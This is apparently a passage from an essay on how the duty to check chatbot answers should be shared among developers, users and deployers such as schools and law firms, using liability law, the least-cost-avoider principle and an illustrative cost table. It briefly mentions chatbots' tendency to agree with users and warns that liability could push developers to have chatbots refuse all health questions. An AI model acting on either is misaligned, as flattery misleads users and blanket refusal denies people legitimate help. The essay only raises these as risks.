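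Another argument is that a general warning leaves users to bear the consequences of errors while doing little to reduce the harm. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that people usually rely too much on AI without intending to. The model's confident tone and tendency to agree with the user contribute to this, as does an interface that makes answers effortless to accept. People may also fall back on the model's answer when a task demands more time and attention than they have. The developer controls the tone and the interface, so it is partly responsible for the habit it asks users to resist.

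A warning that is the same under every answer only lets people choose whether to use the chatbot. This weakens the reply a developer could make, that the warning gives people a choice because those who dislike the risk can stop using the tool.

### The case for users

Only the user knows what she will do with an answer. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller could come from a novelist or from a parent with a feverish child, and the developer may have no way of telling them apart unless the chatbot asks what the information is for. The user is therefore in the best position to decide which answers need checking. However, she may know that an answer is important and still lack the knowledge to find out whether it is wrong.

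No model is free of error, so someone has to catch the mistakes that remain. This is a good reason for users to check some answers, but it doesn't follow that they should bear the loss from every mistake they miss. Drivers have to watch the road, but a car manufacturer is still liable if the brakes fail. The European Union gives a similar reason for its directive, describing liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A developer can spread the cost of rare injuries over millions of users, while one injured person may be unable to bear the cost alone.

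The main risk of holding developers liable is that they may become too cautious. If a company is liable for bad medical advice but gains little from good advice, it may have its chatbot refuse all health questions. People who can't easily see a doctor would lose the most. This risk is a reason to limit liability to errors that a developer could reasonably have prevented, though that would bring back some of the problems of proof that the directive tries to avoid.

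Some people would want users to check even if chatbots made very few mistakes, because independent judgement is valuable in itself. Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators. Losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. But language models can take over reasoning, writing and judgement, which people also need to notice when the model is wrong. The evidence that AI use weakens these abilities is still thin, but the concern is reasonable.

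The need for practice at spotting errors is a better argument for education than for leaving the burden of errors on users. Leaving errors in AI answers for practice would be like leaving mistakes in a medicine leaflet for patients to find. Schools can ask students to work without AI or to investigate its answers, while developers make those answers as accurate as they can.

### Schools, employers and other deployers

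An organisation that gives people a chatbot decides what the chatbot is for, which documents it draws on and who reviews its answers. A school can require students to hand in the sources they used to check a claim. A law firm can have a second person open every case a document cites. These organisations often know the stakes better than the developer does and have more resources than a single user.

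Smaller organisations may lack the money or expertise to do this well, which is one reason the European Union relaxed the duty to train staff. Review can also fail if the reviewer trusts the tool as much as the author did. The Delaware lawyer who filed invented quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so a policy and a training programme are not enough.

Employers also have to allow time for checking. Checking all 100 answers in the earlier example took five hours. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them. An employer that tells staff to check everything, but sets their workload as if every AI answer were ready to use, has not given them time to check.

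### The least-cost avoider

One way to weigh these arguments is the least-cost-avoider principle from the economic analysis of law. It says that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, provided that prevention costs less than the harm. If that party also has to pay when the harm occurs, it has a good reason to prevent it.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells 10,000 customers that they have 30 days to claim a refund when the real limit is 14. If every customer spends three minutes checking, they will spend 500 hours, and if each has a 70% chance of finding the error, about 3,000 will still miss it. An employee could correct the chatbot's policy document in perhaps an hour, so the shop should have the duty to check.

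Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give her landlord. The chatbot hasn't seen her lease and gives the usual period. The developer can't look up the right answer for her, but she can find the clause in three minutes. She is the least-cost avoider, although the developer could easily help by having the chatbot tell her to check the lease.

The best result often requires effort from both users and developers. In the earlier example, harm fell furthest when the user checked the high-stakes answers and the developer also halved the error rate. Users would have less reason to check if they were always fully compensated, and developers would have less reason to improve their models if users never received compensation. Reducing compensation when the injured person was at fault, as the directive allows, is a rough way to give both sides an incentive.

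Giving the duty to whoever can prevent an error at the lowest cost is meant to be efficient, but it can be unfair. In theory, that person might be a user who reads poorly or is seriously ill, and who couldn't prevent the error in practice.

### A casual question, health advice and a court filing

If acting on an error wastes L minutes, a check saves e × d × L minutes on average, where e is again the error rate and d is the share of errors that a check finds. The table uses an error rate of 5%, which is illustrative, as are all the other figures.

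| Case | Cost of acting on an error | Errors the check finds | Time per check | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year a film came out | 10 minutes | 70% | 3 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Health advice, checked with a pharmacist | 2 days | 70% | 15 minutes | About 100 minutes |
| Whether a case in a court filing exists | 20 hours | 100% | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |

Checking the answer to the casual question is not worth the user's time, because it takes three minutes and saves an average of 21 seconds. The developer still has a good reason to reduce such errors, because small losses add up. If 5% of a million answers each waste ten minutes of someone's time, users lose more than 8,000 hours in total. Some errors will not be worth anyone's time to prevent, and users can reasonably put up with those.

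Health advice at home is the hardest case because neither users nor developers can prevent the harm alone. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which language models alone made the right choice about what to do, such as whether to seek care, in 56.3% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than people who relied on their ordinary resources. Telling users to look things up is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

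Developers should carry most of the duty. They can have the chatbot ask about missing symptoms and send people to a doctor when the signs are serious, and they can test whole conversations with members of the public instead of testing only the model. Users should have a small, specific duty to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking an unfamiliar dose or deciding that a worrying symptom can wait. In the table, this check is well worth a 15-minute call. Checking is much harder for people who can't easily reach a professional, so developers should carry correspondingly more of the duty for them.

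The lawyer should have the main duty to check the court filing. She has access to a legal database, the client pays for her time, and she knows what each case is supposed to prove. The judge and the client can't see which sentences came from a chatbot, and they rely on her to have checked them all. Her firm can help by routinely having a second person check filings, and a company that sells a specialist legal tool should link every citation to the passage that supports it. Neither step should relieve her of responsibility for what she signs. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer than checking that it exists, but at these figures, even 20 minutes per case would be worthwhile.
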